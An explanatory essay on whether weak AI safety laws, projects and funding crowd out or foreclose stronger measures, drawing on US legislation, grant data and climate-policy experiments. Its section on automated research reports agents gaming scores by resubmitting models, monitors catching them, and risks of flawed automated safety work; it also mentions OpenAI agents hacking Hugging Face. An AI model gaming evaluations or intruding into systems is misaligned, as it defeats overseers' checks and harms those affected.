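# Crowding out and foreclosure by flawed AI safety efforts

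## What it means for a safety effort to crowd out or foreclose a better one

Efforts to make AI safer range from research projects and company promises to binding law, and many fall well short of what their own supporters want. A weak effort usually does some good, but if it takes the place of a better one, it can leave people with less protection than they would otherwise have had. This became a practical concern in American politics in 2025 and 2026, when states passed modest laws on the most capable AI systems and Congress began to consider its own.

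At the end of 2026, a hypothetical advocate in Washington has a small staff and one session of Congress to plan for. She thinks Congress can pass a bill requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But she wants mandatory testing, in which outside experts examine each powerful model before release and the developer has to fix what they find. She has to decide whether to back the transparency bill now or hold out for testing.

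Both options resemble proposals in Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists transparency rules, mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals, with no consensus on which could end up in a final law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in November, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review powerful models before release.

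In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations signed a letter to the Senate that makes the case for holding out for stronger rules. The signatories argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards, and they count mandatory independent evaluation as part of the minimum they expect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's transparency law falls short because officials might learn from a developer's disclosures that a catastrophe is imminent and have no legal power to act. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) say they think a federal law that sets disclosure duties and then stops the states from demanding more could do as much harm as having no regulation.

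Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, argued for accepting the bill under consideration. He was answering writers who disliked state laws and wanted a uniform federal law, not stricter rules. His reasoning also applies to people who hold out for stricter rules. If the modest bill fails, the likely result is a worse law or none, and four years is a very long time to wait when regulating AI. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He is still glad when weak rules pass, but he would put any extra effort into strong ones.

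The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bind for governments generally: acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. The advocate's two sets of advisers mostly agree about disclosure, which even Brennan and colleagues call necessary, but they disagree about what happens to mandatory testing once a transparency law exists. She can't settle that by reading the transparency bill more closely, because it is a question of cause and effect.

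### The efforts and the ways they can fail

"Effort" covers research projects, voluntary commitments, safety frameworks, and state and federal laws. A research project might study how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. One example is the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026, which AP describes as largely voluntary steps like internal and external audits. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. State laws are legally binding, but only within one state's reach. Federal laws apply across the country and can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

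AI laws tend to draw on what companies already do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared frontier AI bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would make developers publish safety protocols. Leading companies already publish some of what those protocols would contain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. A law that copies existing practice makes companies' promises enforceable but changes little at first, which is why Dickens calls compulsory publication of safety frameworks a minor win. Much of such a law's value or harm probably comes from how it affects later measures.

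A *weak measure* is a safety project, pledge or rule that falls well short of a better alternative someone could pursue. It *crowds out* the better measure when it uses a resource both need, such as money, staff, public concern or legislative time, and less of the better measure gets done as a result. If the advocate's two lobbyists spend the spring on the transparency bill, she has nobody to brief members on testing. Dickens calls this opportunity cost. He also raises the possibility of "regulation fatigue", in which the scarce resource is public concern and people who see some rules in place lose their appetite for more.

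A weak measure *forecloses* a better one when it changes the law, the bargaining position or the interests involved so that the better one becomes harder or impossible to adopt later. The plainest way this happens is through a ceiling, a federal provision that bars states from adopting stricter rules (a floor bars only laxer ones). In June 2026 a group of House members led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and ARI's president objected that it turned a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by November Trahan was reworking a bill she had written with Obernolte so that it would override only less stringent state laws. Drafters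 can therefore sometimes remove the clause that forecloses stricter rules and keep the duties on developers.

Crowding out can end when the resource becomes available again, such as in a new budget or legislative session, but foreclosure lasts until somebody undoes the change. That may require a new law and the consent of people who now like things as they are.

A *stepping stone* is a weak measure that raises the chance of a stronger one. For instance, incident reports might reveal alarming behaviour and persuade legislators to support testing. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that AI companies fought a 2025 California reporting bill because they saw it as a first step towards stricter regulation. Their opposition is good evidence that they feared stricter rules would follow, but rather weak evidence that they were right. The same law can also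 help and block a stronger measure. A federal act could produce incident reports that build support for testing while barring any state from requiring it.

A critic who claims that a safety measure crowds out or forecloses a better one has to say what it displaced, whereas a critic can call a measure useless or directly harmful without mentioning any alternative. Dickens, for example, can't see what compulsory advance notice of large training runs would achieve by itself, though he sees no real harm in it either. A safety test could be directly harmful if developers tuned a model to pass it and then released the model because it passed, when they would otherwise have held it back.

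### Three conditions for a displacement claim

First, there has to be a better alternative that is live, meaning that someone can describe it and has a realistic prospect of getting it adopted. Salib applies this test in answering critics, arguing that rejecting a bill makes sense only if they can say what a better one would look like and have reason to expect it from Congress. In June 2025 he saw little sign of either. By the end of 2026 the prospects had improved. The bill for National Security Agency reviews has sponsors in both parties, and Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Mandatory testing is therefore live, but still a long shot. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January unless this one passes first. The new majorities also fall short of the two-thirds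 needed to override a veto, and the president, as AP notes, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

For the claim to hold, the two measures must also be linked, either because both draw on the same scarce resource or because one changes the starting point from which people would pursue the better one. Dickens argues that his speaking up for two modest state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, crowds out nothing because no stronger bill is competing with them. He is right about statements of support, which take an organisation an afternoon and perhaps slightly muddle its message. But a group that spends a year drafting and lobbying for the same bill uses far more of its resources. Whether a bill crowds anything out can therefore depend on who backs it and how.

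The last condition is *counterfactual*: without the weak measure, the better one would have passed, or would have passed sooner or in a stronger form. Brennan and colleagues cite Washington State's law on facial recognition, which passed with Microsoft's support at a time when many advocates wanted to ban police use outright. They describe the law as prescribing optional audits and consultation. The advocates had a better alternative in view, and the law could plausibly have displaced it, since both measures dealt with the same practice. But Brennan and colleagues don't show that legislators would have voted for a ban if the weaker bill had never existed. California's reporting bill is an even weaker example. The governor had vetoed a stricter measure the year before, as Semafor notes, so the modest bill can't have caused that defeat and could at most have discouraged a second attempt.

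In an invented case, a state senate committee has one hearing slot left for technology bills. A disclosure bill takes the slot and passes. A testing bill that would have had a 40 per cent chance of passing with the slot now has a 10 per cent chance. All the conditions hold, and the disclosure bill has lowered the testing bill's chance of passing by 30 percentage points.

Now suppose that no senator was ever willing to sponsor the testing bill. Its chance is zero with or without the disclosure bill, so the disclosure bill displaces nothing. Or suppose that the testing bill sits with a different committee, which has its own slot and staff, and that the disclosure law changes nobody's mind about testing. The testing bill's chance is then 40 per cent either way. Finally, suppose that the testing bill has a sponsor and needs the same slot as the disclosure bill, but the committee chair has promised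 the slot to a bill on data-centre taxes if the disclosure bill is dropped. The disclosure and testing bills compete for the slot, but withdrawing the disclosure bill would leave the testing bill's chance at 10 per cent.

Strictly, the counterfactual comparison is enough on its own, because a weak measure can't reduce the chances of an alternative that had none, or of one it has no way of affecting. The other two conditions are worth keeping because people can check them using records of sponsors, budgets and committee calendars, whereas no one can observe what would have happened without the disclosure bill. A loss of 30 points does not by itself make the bill a mistake, since the bill also does some good, which must be weighed separately against the loss.

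### Why history alone rarely settles the matter

We can't observe what would have happened without a weak rule, so the obvious substitute is to collect past weak rules and see whether strong ones followed. But *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a correlation between two events seems to indicate either that one causes the other or that they have a common cause. If no strong rule followed a weak one, the weak rule may have displaced it. Indifference may also explain both, if the public never cared much and its representatives passed a weak rule and stopped there.

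Comparing states that passed a weak AI law with states that didn't can be badly misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the public cares little about AI in 50 of 100 states, and 40 of those 50 pass a weak law as an easy gesture. In the other 50, the public is very concerned, most legislators hold out for a stronger law, and only 10 states pass a weak one. Later, 10 per cent of the low-concern states and 60 per cent of the high-concern states pass a strong law, whether or not they had passed a weak one. The weak law has no effect in this example, yet strong laws pass in only 10 of the 50 states that had a weak one (20 per cent), compared with 25 of the 50 that didn't (50 per cent). A researcher who compares only these percentages may well conclude that weak laws block strong ones. If instead 40 high-concern states and 10 low-concern states had passed the weak law, the percentages would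 be reversed, and weak laws would appear to lead to strong ones.

Besley and Case's *Unnatural Experiments?* examines this problem in American state policy, using workers' compensation as its case. They argue that if legislators respond to economic and political conditions, a researcher may have to identify and control for the conditions that influenced them before estimating a policy's effects. Dickens had the same problem when he looked for evidence that weak regulations lead to strong ones. He could think of cases for and against, but he could not tell whether the weak rules had caused the strong ones or a trend in attitudes had caused both.

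Companies may back a weak measure because they expect a strong one. Brennan and colleagues describe technology firms that moved in 2019 from resisting regulation of facial recognition to supporting soft versions of it, as calls for bans grew. If this is common, weak measures will tend to appear where strong ones are most likely to pass. Some strong laws will pass in those places anyway, and the weak measures will then seem to have helped, even though companies backed them to block stronger ones.

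It will be hard to tell what drives events in Washington, for the same reasons. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, supporters of the state transparency laws will want to credit those laws. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told AP that state laws were raising the pressure on Congress. But she also pointed to a more engaged public, and in an AP-NORC poll that September 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Concern that widespread could produce both the state laws and the federal one. If Congress passes nothing, critics will blame the September accord for reducing the pressure, but the president's dislike of regulation could explain both why the accord was voluntary and why no law passed.

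Better evidence has to separate the effects of the weak measure from the effects of the conditions that produced it. Experimenters can do this by telling a random subset of participants that a weak policy exists, then asking all participants how much they want a stronger one. Historians have to look for cases where a weak rule was adopted or failed more or less by chance, such as through a single vote or a court ruling. Alternatively, they can look for records of a legislator dropping a stronger bill and citing the weaker one as the reason.

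## Competition for AI safety funding and staff

Money is the easiest resource to trace when a weak project crowds out a better one, because it appears in budgets and grant lists. How much funding a weak project diverts from better ones depends on what its donors would otherwise have done with the money. If total funding is fixed, for instance because a foundation has set aside a certain sum for the year, other projects lose every dollar the weak project receives. If donors give more when they find more projects they like, the weak project may take nothing from the better ones.

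Most projects probably draw only part of their funding from better safety work. Suppose a project with a budget of $1 million studies a minor problem in AI safety. Donors who would otherwise have funded better safety work supply 40 per cent of the budget, and the rest comes from people who would have given it to an art museum. The project displaces $400,000 of better work. If a dollar spent on it does half as much good as a dollar spent on the better work, the project is worth $500,000 of better work, so AI safety comes out slightly ahead, though the museum loses $600,000. If a dollar does only a quarter as much good, AI safety loses. To break even, the project has to do 40 per cent as much good per dollar as the better work, the same percentage as the displaced share of its budget. If the pool of funding is fixed, the displaced share is 100 per cent, and any project worse than the one it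 replaces is a loss.

A project's success can bring new donations to better groups. If a project diverts $400,000 from those groups, but newspapers cover it and their readers give the groups $500,000, the groups end up with $100,000 more than if the project had never existed. An embarrassing failure could instead drive donors away.

Some AI safety funding pools are fixed and others can grow, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes examples of both. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai had $1 million from one donor and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money ran out after 33 projects. In a round like that, funding a weak project leaves another without a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round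 but recommended about $63 million. A second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had joined, but Tallinn's share alone was $34 million, more than the top of the expected range.

Funds that look separate can share a donor, though. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest funder in the field. Moskovitz also gives through SFF and a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. A project that moves from one of these funds to another may still be relying on Moskovitz's money.

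### What studies of charitable giving have measured

Nobody has tested experimentally how adding a weak AI safety project changes where donors give. Economists have spent decades studying the related question of whether private donors give less to a charity after it receives a government grant. Early studies found very little crowding out. But a famine or recession can lead donors and governments to give at the same time, which hides any displacement. Once economists corrected for this, they began to find large effects.

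Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns from more than 8,000 American charities over several years and put crowding out at about 75 per cent. So if a charity gets a government grant of $1 million, its private donations fall by about $750,000 and it ends up only $250,000 better off. (An earlier working paper by Andreoni and Payne under the same title had 72 per cent.)

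Donations could fall because donors decide that their taxes have already paid for the charity, or because the charity does less fundraising once the grant arrives. *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003) had already found that arts and social service organisations cut their fundraising significantly after a grant. In the larger sample, reduced fundraising accounts for 70 per cent of the crowding out, or about $525,000 of the $750,000, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* Some donors may give more after a grant because they take it as a sign that the charity is good.

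The 75 per cent figure may not apply directly to AI safety.

The figure covers gifts to the charity that received the grant, but a weak project does its harm by taking gifts from a different organisation. Gifts to the grant recipient can fall while gifts to other organisations rise. For example, if Coefficient pays for a weak project in full and the project stops asking other donors for money, those donors can fund something better.

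A field with few large funders also differs from one in which thousands of charities ask millions of households for donations. Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* used more detailed data, from over 6,000 charities for up to 15 years. It found that gifts from individuals hardly changed after a government grant, and that part of the fall in giving came from other charities giving less. The second finding is more relevant to AI safety, because foundations supply most of the field's money, and their staff read each other's grant lists and can adjust quickly. But when a handful of people make the decisions, an average over thousands of charities is a poor guide to what any of them will do, so it's better to ask them.

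The signalling effect is just as hard to measure. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and had raised $71 million in total by September 2026, according to Manifund. Coefficient's grant may have reassured the other donors, or they may have funded BlueDot for the same reasons Coefficient did.

### How much money there is, and what funders lack

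Manifund's figures for the main philanthropic funders, in millions of dollars, are partly guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

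On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from about 72 per cent to 54 per cent while the total more than triples. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and not all of Coefficient's total is for AI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. The table also leaves out what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety research, security and training alone in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

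The pool of funding changes from year to year, but its growth doesn't mean that weak projects attracted the new money. Coefficient says it is giving more because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donors. Many of those donors would be people who own shares in AI companies. TNW traces the projection to Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, who put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, enough for about $37 billion of giving a year at a 10 per cent payout. Only some of it would go to AI safety. TNW also points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. A crash could shrink the pool quickly, and projects that had not reduced each other's funding in 2026 would then have to compete for it.

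In its 2026 job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, describes its biggest current constraint on grantmaking as "people, not funding". Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

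A weak proposal can delay other grants by taking up grantmakers' time, even if the foundation has money for everything. On average, each of Coefficient's grantmakers accounts for more than $10 million in grants a year. At that rate, a grantmaker who spends two weeks of a fifty-week year investigating a weak proposal delays about $400,000 in other grants. Muehlhauser expects a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, in which case the same two weeks would delay $1.2 million or more. The other projects may get their money eventually, but a delay matters if Coefficient is right about how soon powerful AI could arrive.

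A commenter who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF disputed this account in a reply to Muehlhauser. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they weren't fully funded if they were so easy to find. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other sources, some are waiting for Coefficient's staff to get to them, and some could do good with more money but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. The last reason suggests that money is still somewhat scarce. A funder with a bar is saving its money for better uses, now or later, and funding a weak project that wrongly passes the bar leaves less for them.

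### Staff, mentors and the pull of the companies

Staff numbers can't grow as fast as budgets. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These counts, based on organisations' team pages and published research, are rough and may well be low. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, while Coefficient's spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

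Fellowships will probably turn out 2,000 or more junior researchers in 2026, and the field has too few experienced people to supervise them. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety tend to want to do research themselves. If a senior researcher can supervise four fellows and a weak project takes up two of those places, more funding can't add two places that year, because it takes years to become a good supervisor. However, a fellow who learns to run experiments on a dull question can use the same skills on a better one, and may be supervising others a few years later.

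Critics of the frontier developers make the broader complaint that company safety teams draw staff away from independent work. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 summary of 31 interviews, found that the companies wanted experienced researchers who could get through a backlog of experiments, and that independent groups with fewer than ten staff wanted much the same people. Coefficient now gives its grantees money for higher salaries so that they can compete. It also thinks many people, especially at frontier developers, could achieve more by starting their own projects, and in September 2026 it launched a programme to fund such founders.

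The defence of company hiring is that company researchers can work on models before release and change how the company trains them, which outsiders can't do. High salaries may also bring in people who would otherwise have worked in finance or on making AI more powerful, in which case the independent groups have lost nobody. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thinks the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This could mean that the companies haven't taken very many people, but that number would still be a large share of a field of about 1,100.

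Settling the dispute would require knowing what the companies' recruits would have done otherwise. The complaint seems strongest for senior people, whom independent groups can't easily replace, and for work that depends on independence. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research helped investigate. An OpenAI employee with the same skills could not have given the public the same assurance. The complaint is much weaker for junior researchers, because there are more of them than independent groups can supervise.

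### Why some problems attract more money than others

A funder can crowd out good work without preferring weak projects to strong ones. Muehlhauser distinguishes between responding to applications and what he calls active grantmaking, in which his staff identify a gap, sketch an organisation that could fill it and look for a founder. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar. His list of gaps includes a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for verifying international agreements, and he says that nobody has submitted a good application for many of the critical gaps. An overstretched funder will therefore tend to fund work on problems that people already know how to write proposals for.

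Funders, journals and employers also favour work with measurable results. A researcher who can show that a model gives in to flattery 30 per cent less often has an easier time with them than one who spends two years on a problem that has no test. Some easy problems matter a great deal, and starting with a tractable one is often sensible. This becomes a problem when a score improves but the risk does not fall by much.

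In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safe behaviour, with the same models' general capability. They found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. A project that raised such a score could therefore take credit and funding for progress that would have happened anyway as companies made their models more capable. Ren and another group later built MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model says things it believes are false, so that a model can't score well simply by knowing more.

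### Whether automated research changes what is scarce

By 2026 AI systems could do some of this research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code.

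For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, so the gains can't come from using a bigger model. This addresses part of the problem Ren and colleagues raised. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average.

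The comparison favors the agents because they could try something, see the score and try again, while the humans got only one attempt. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960 before the cost of the graphics processors, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

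Computing power can evidently replace some of the researchers' time on problems like these, and funders are already paying for more computing. Coefficient encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

People still have to build the benchmarks, and one is not enough. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A failure that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because each experiment would take much longer and use far more computing power.

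Other problems may not suit this method even with unlimited computing power. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks on which people can't easily tell good work from bad, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with serious errors even without trying to deceive anyone. A developer might then release a dangerous model believing it to be safe. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents did cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Monitors caught those attempts because the experiment had clear rules, which vague tasks lack.

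Cheap automated work could make the selection problem worse if funders spend heavily on whatever AI agents can measure, but it could also free experienced people to work on questions that have no benchmark. A funder who still pays senior researchers to look for better ways to train away sycophancy is probably using up time needed for those harder questions, and buying more graphics processors won't replace that time.

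## Whether small measures reduce public demand for larger ones

Advocates of a strong AI law need public support as well as money and staff, and a weak law could reduce or increase that support. Suppose Congress passes the transparency bill and a voter hears about it on the news. She might decide that the government is now dealing with AI and turn her attention to other concerns, which Dickens calls "regulation fatigue". Or she might reason that AI must be dangerous if even this Congress acted, and find compulsory testing less extreme now that developers already have to report to the government.

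Psychologists have explanations for both reactions. Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, discuss why one environmentally friendly act sometimes leads to another. People may come to see themselves as environmentalists or want to be consistent. But an act can also discourage the next one through moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed as permission for a lapse. Several studies have questioned whether moral licensing replicates. Because theory allows either result, the useful evidence is about the size of each effect.

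### The carbon tax experiments

The closest evidence comes from climate policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Green Energy Nudges Come With a Hidden Cost* (2019) describes six experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein. The experiments tested whether a mild policy reduces support for a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more but costs people money. The mild policy was a green-energy default, under which electricity companies would automatically enrol households in a renewable energy plan and let them opt out. Behavioural economists call this kind of policy a nudge, because it steers people without forbidding anything.

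In experiment 1A, 201 people read about the default and about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, then imagined that they were policymakers. One group could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70.3 per cent adopted it. The other group could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and 55 per cent adopted the tax, either alone or with the default. Even though people could choose both, offering the default seems to have reduced support for the tax by about 15 percentage points.

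Experiments 1B and 2 used the same design with more people. In 3A, 3B and 4, participants decided on the two policies one after the other, and the researchers varied which came first. The table gives the percentage of participants who supported the carbon tax:

| Experiment | Tax alone, or tax first | Default also available, or default first |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| 1B, tax described mildly | 71.9 | 63.4 |
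| 1B, costs to households stressed | 45.5 | 37.7 |
| 2, green-energy default | 45.0 | 26.0 |
| 2, pension default | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| 3A | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| 3B, policy school graduates | 76.3 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 60.4 |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons that used the green-energy default. Three of the falls (both in 1B and the one in 4) are not statistically significant on their own, but the average fall of 0.30 standard deviations across all seven is clearly different from zero. That is fairly small by the usual conventions, though a fall of 8 to 19 percentage points could decide a close vote.

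Experiment 2 included a pension default to test another explanation, that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. The default did not change support for the carbon tax, so the fall in support appears only when the mild policy addresses the same problem. Experiment 3A also paired a pension default with a rise in the social security tax, and support for the rise fell from 59 per cent to 41 per cent when people considered the default first. Considering a tax first did not change support for the default.

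The participants in 3B were 641 graduates of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in a job that influenced policy. They reacted much as the general sample did. They also wrongly rated the default as slightly more effective than the tax. Hagmann and his colleagues think a nudge gives people false hope of solving a problem cheaply, and that people who want to avoid a painful policy are tempted to believe in it. But even participants who knew the tax would do more were less likely to choose it when the default was available.

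In Experiment 4, some participants who saw the default first also learned that such defaults move only a fraction of households to green energy, and that home electricity causes only a small part of carbon emissions. In this group 71.5 per cent supported the tax, so the information removed the fall in support caused by seeing the default first. Support for the default itself was only slightly lower, at 79 per cent compared with 82 per cent among people who saw it first without the information. Telling participants that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked just as well.

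An advocate who backs the transparency bill could therefore say that it won't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and would probably lose few supporters. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, gives related advice to people who promote green habits, which is to present each habit as a step towards the larger goal. But calling a bill a first step can harden opposition to it, as it did among the AI companies that fought California's reporting bill. Legislators who want credit for a law will also tend to exaggerate what it does, and companies that dislike testing have no reason to correct them.

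### When people have already done something themselves

A larger body of research concerns whether people who save energy or recycle at home become less interested in government action. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) reports survey experiments in Japan in which reminding people of what they had already done to save energy reduced their support for government action on climate change. Werfel's explanation is that people came to think there had been enough progress.

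*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found something similar in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research, a research institute there, 1,846 owners of small rural properties took part. Those who first read about how saving energy and reducing waste at home helps the climate were less likely to support climate policy for agriculture. The message was less likely to reduce support for biodiversity policy. This fits the pension result in Hagmann's second experiment, since in both cases people seem to have felt that one particular problem was being dealt with.

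By contrast, *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. Support fell only when the researchers described the policy as costing individuals rather than industry. If that holds for AI, it is good news for the advocate, because developers would pay for compulsory testing and most voters would notice no cost. Voters with nothing to lose from testing have less reason to persuade themselves that transparency is enough. However, experiment 1B only weakly supports this idea. Stressing the costs of the carbon tax made it much less popular, but did not increase the amount of support it lost to the default.

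*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 estimates from 22 studies. When an intervention got people to take one green action, their intention to take another rose by 0.17 standard deviations on average, but their other green behaviour (−0.03) and their support for policy (−0.01) hardly changed. Geiger and colleagues later updated the analysis with 38 studies and about 26,600 participants. They found strong evidence that one green action has no effect on other behaviour, and weak evidence that it has none on intentions. They did not look at policy support.

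An average near zero makes a general tendency towards complacency unlikely, though it can hide rises in some studies and falls in others. Hagmann's carbon tax experiments found a much larger fall in support, perhaps because they offered people a rival policy, whereas most of this research looks at people's own good deeds. Those experiments are the better guide here because a weak AI law is also a rival policy.

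The best-known reason to expect the opposite result is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from 1984, reported a correlation of .17 under the best conditions and described it as small. If half of all the people in two equal groups agreed to the large request, a correlation of .17 would mean that about 58 per cent agreed in the group that had first accepted a small request, and about 42 per cent in the other. On a common scale, this effect is roughly as large as the fall in support for the carbon tax.

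But the people in those experiments had agreed to something themselves, unlike a voter who hears that Congress has passed a law. The effect might apply better to legislators. A senator who has voted for a transparency bill has publicly accepted that AI needs regulation, and she may want to look consistent when a testing bill arrives. This is a guess, since agreeing to a stranger's request is very different from voting in the Senate.

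The advocate could also reverse the order by demanding testing and settling for transparency when Congress refuses, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found that the technique makes people slightly more likely to agree to a request (a correlation of .126), but its effect on whether they then act on it (.052) was not statistically significant. The 1984 analysis found that it worked only when the second request followed quickly, and Congress usually moves slowly. Even when the technique works, it gets people to accept the smaller request, which here is the weaker transparency bill.

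### What experiments on AI have tested

In AI, the most familiar claim of this kind is about warnings rather than laws. Critics say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and job losses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds several doubtful steps in this argument. One is the claim that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more worry about extinction.

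*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. The experiments randomly assigned each participant to read five news headlines with short introductions, or to read none. One set of headlines was about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its present harms, and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between sets. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

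As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the same ratings for present harms, which if anything rose slightly (by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance). In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

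One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, at least from a single reading.

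People can evidently hold two worries about AI at once. But newspaper space and time for committee hearings are limited, so warnings about extinction could still displace other subjects there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The study's ratings also measure concern rather than demand for a law. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article does not report the results.

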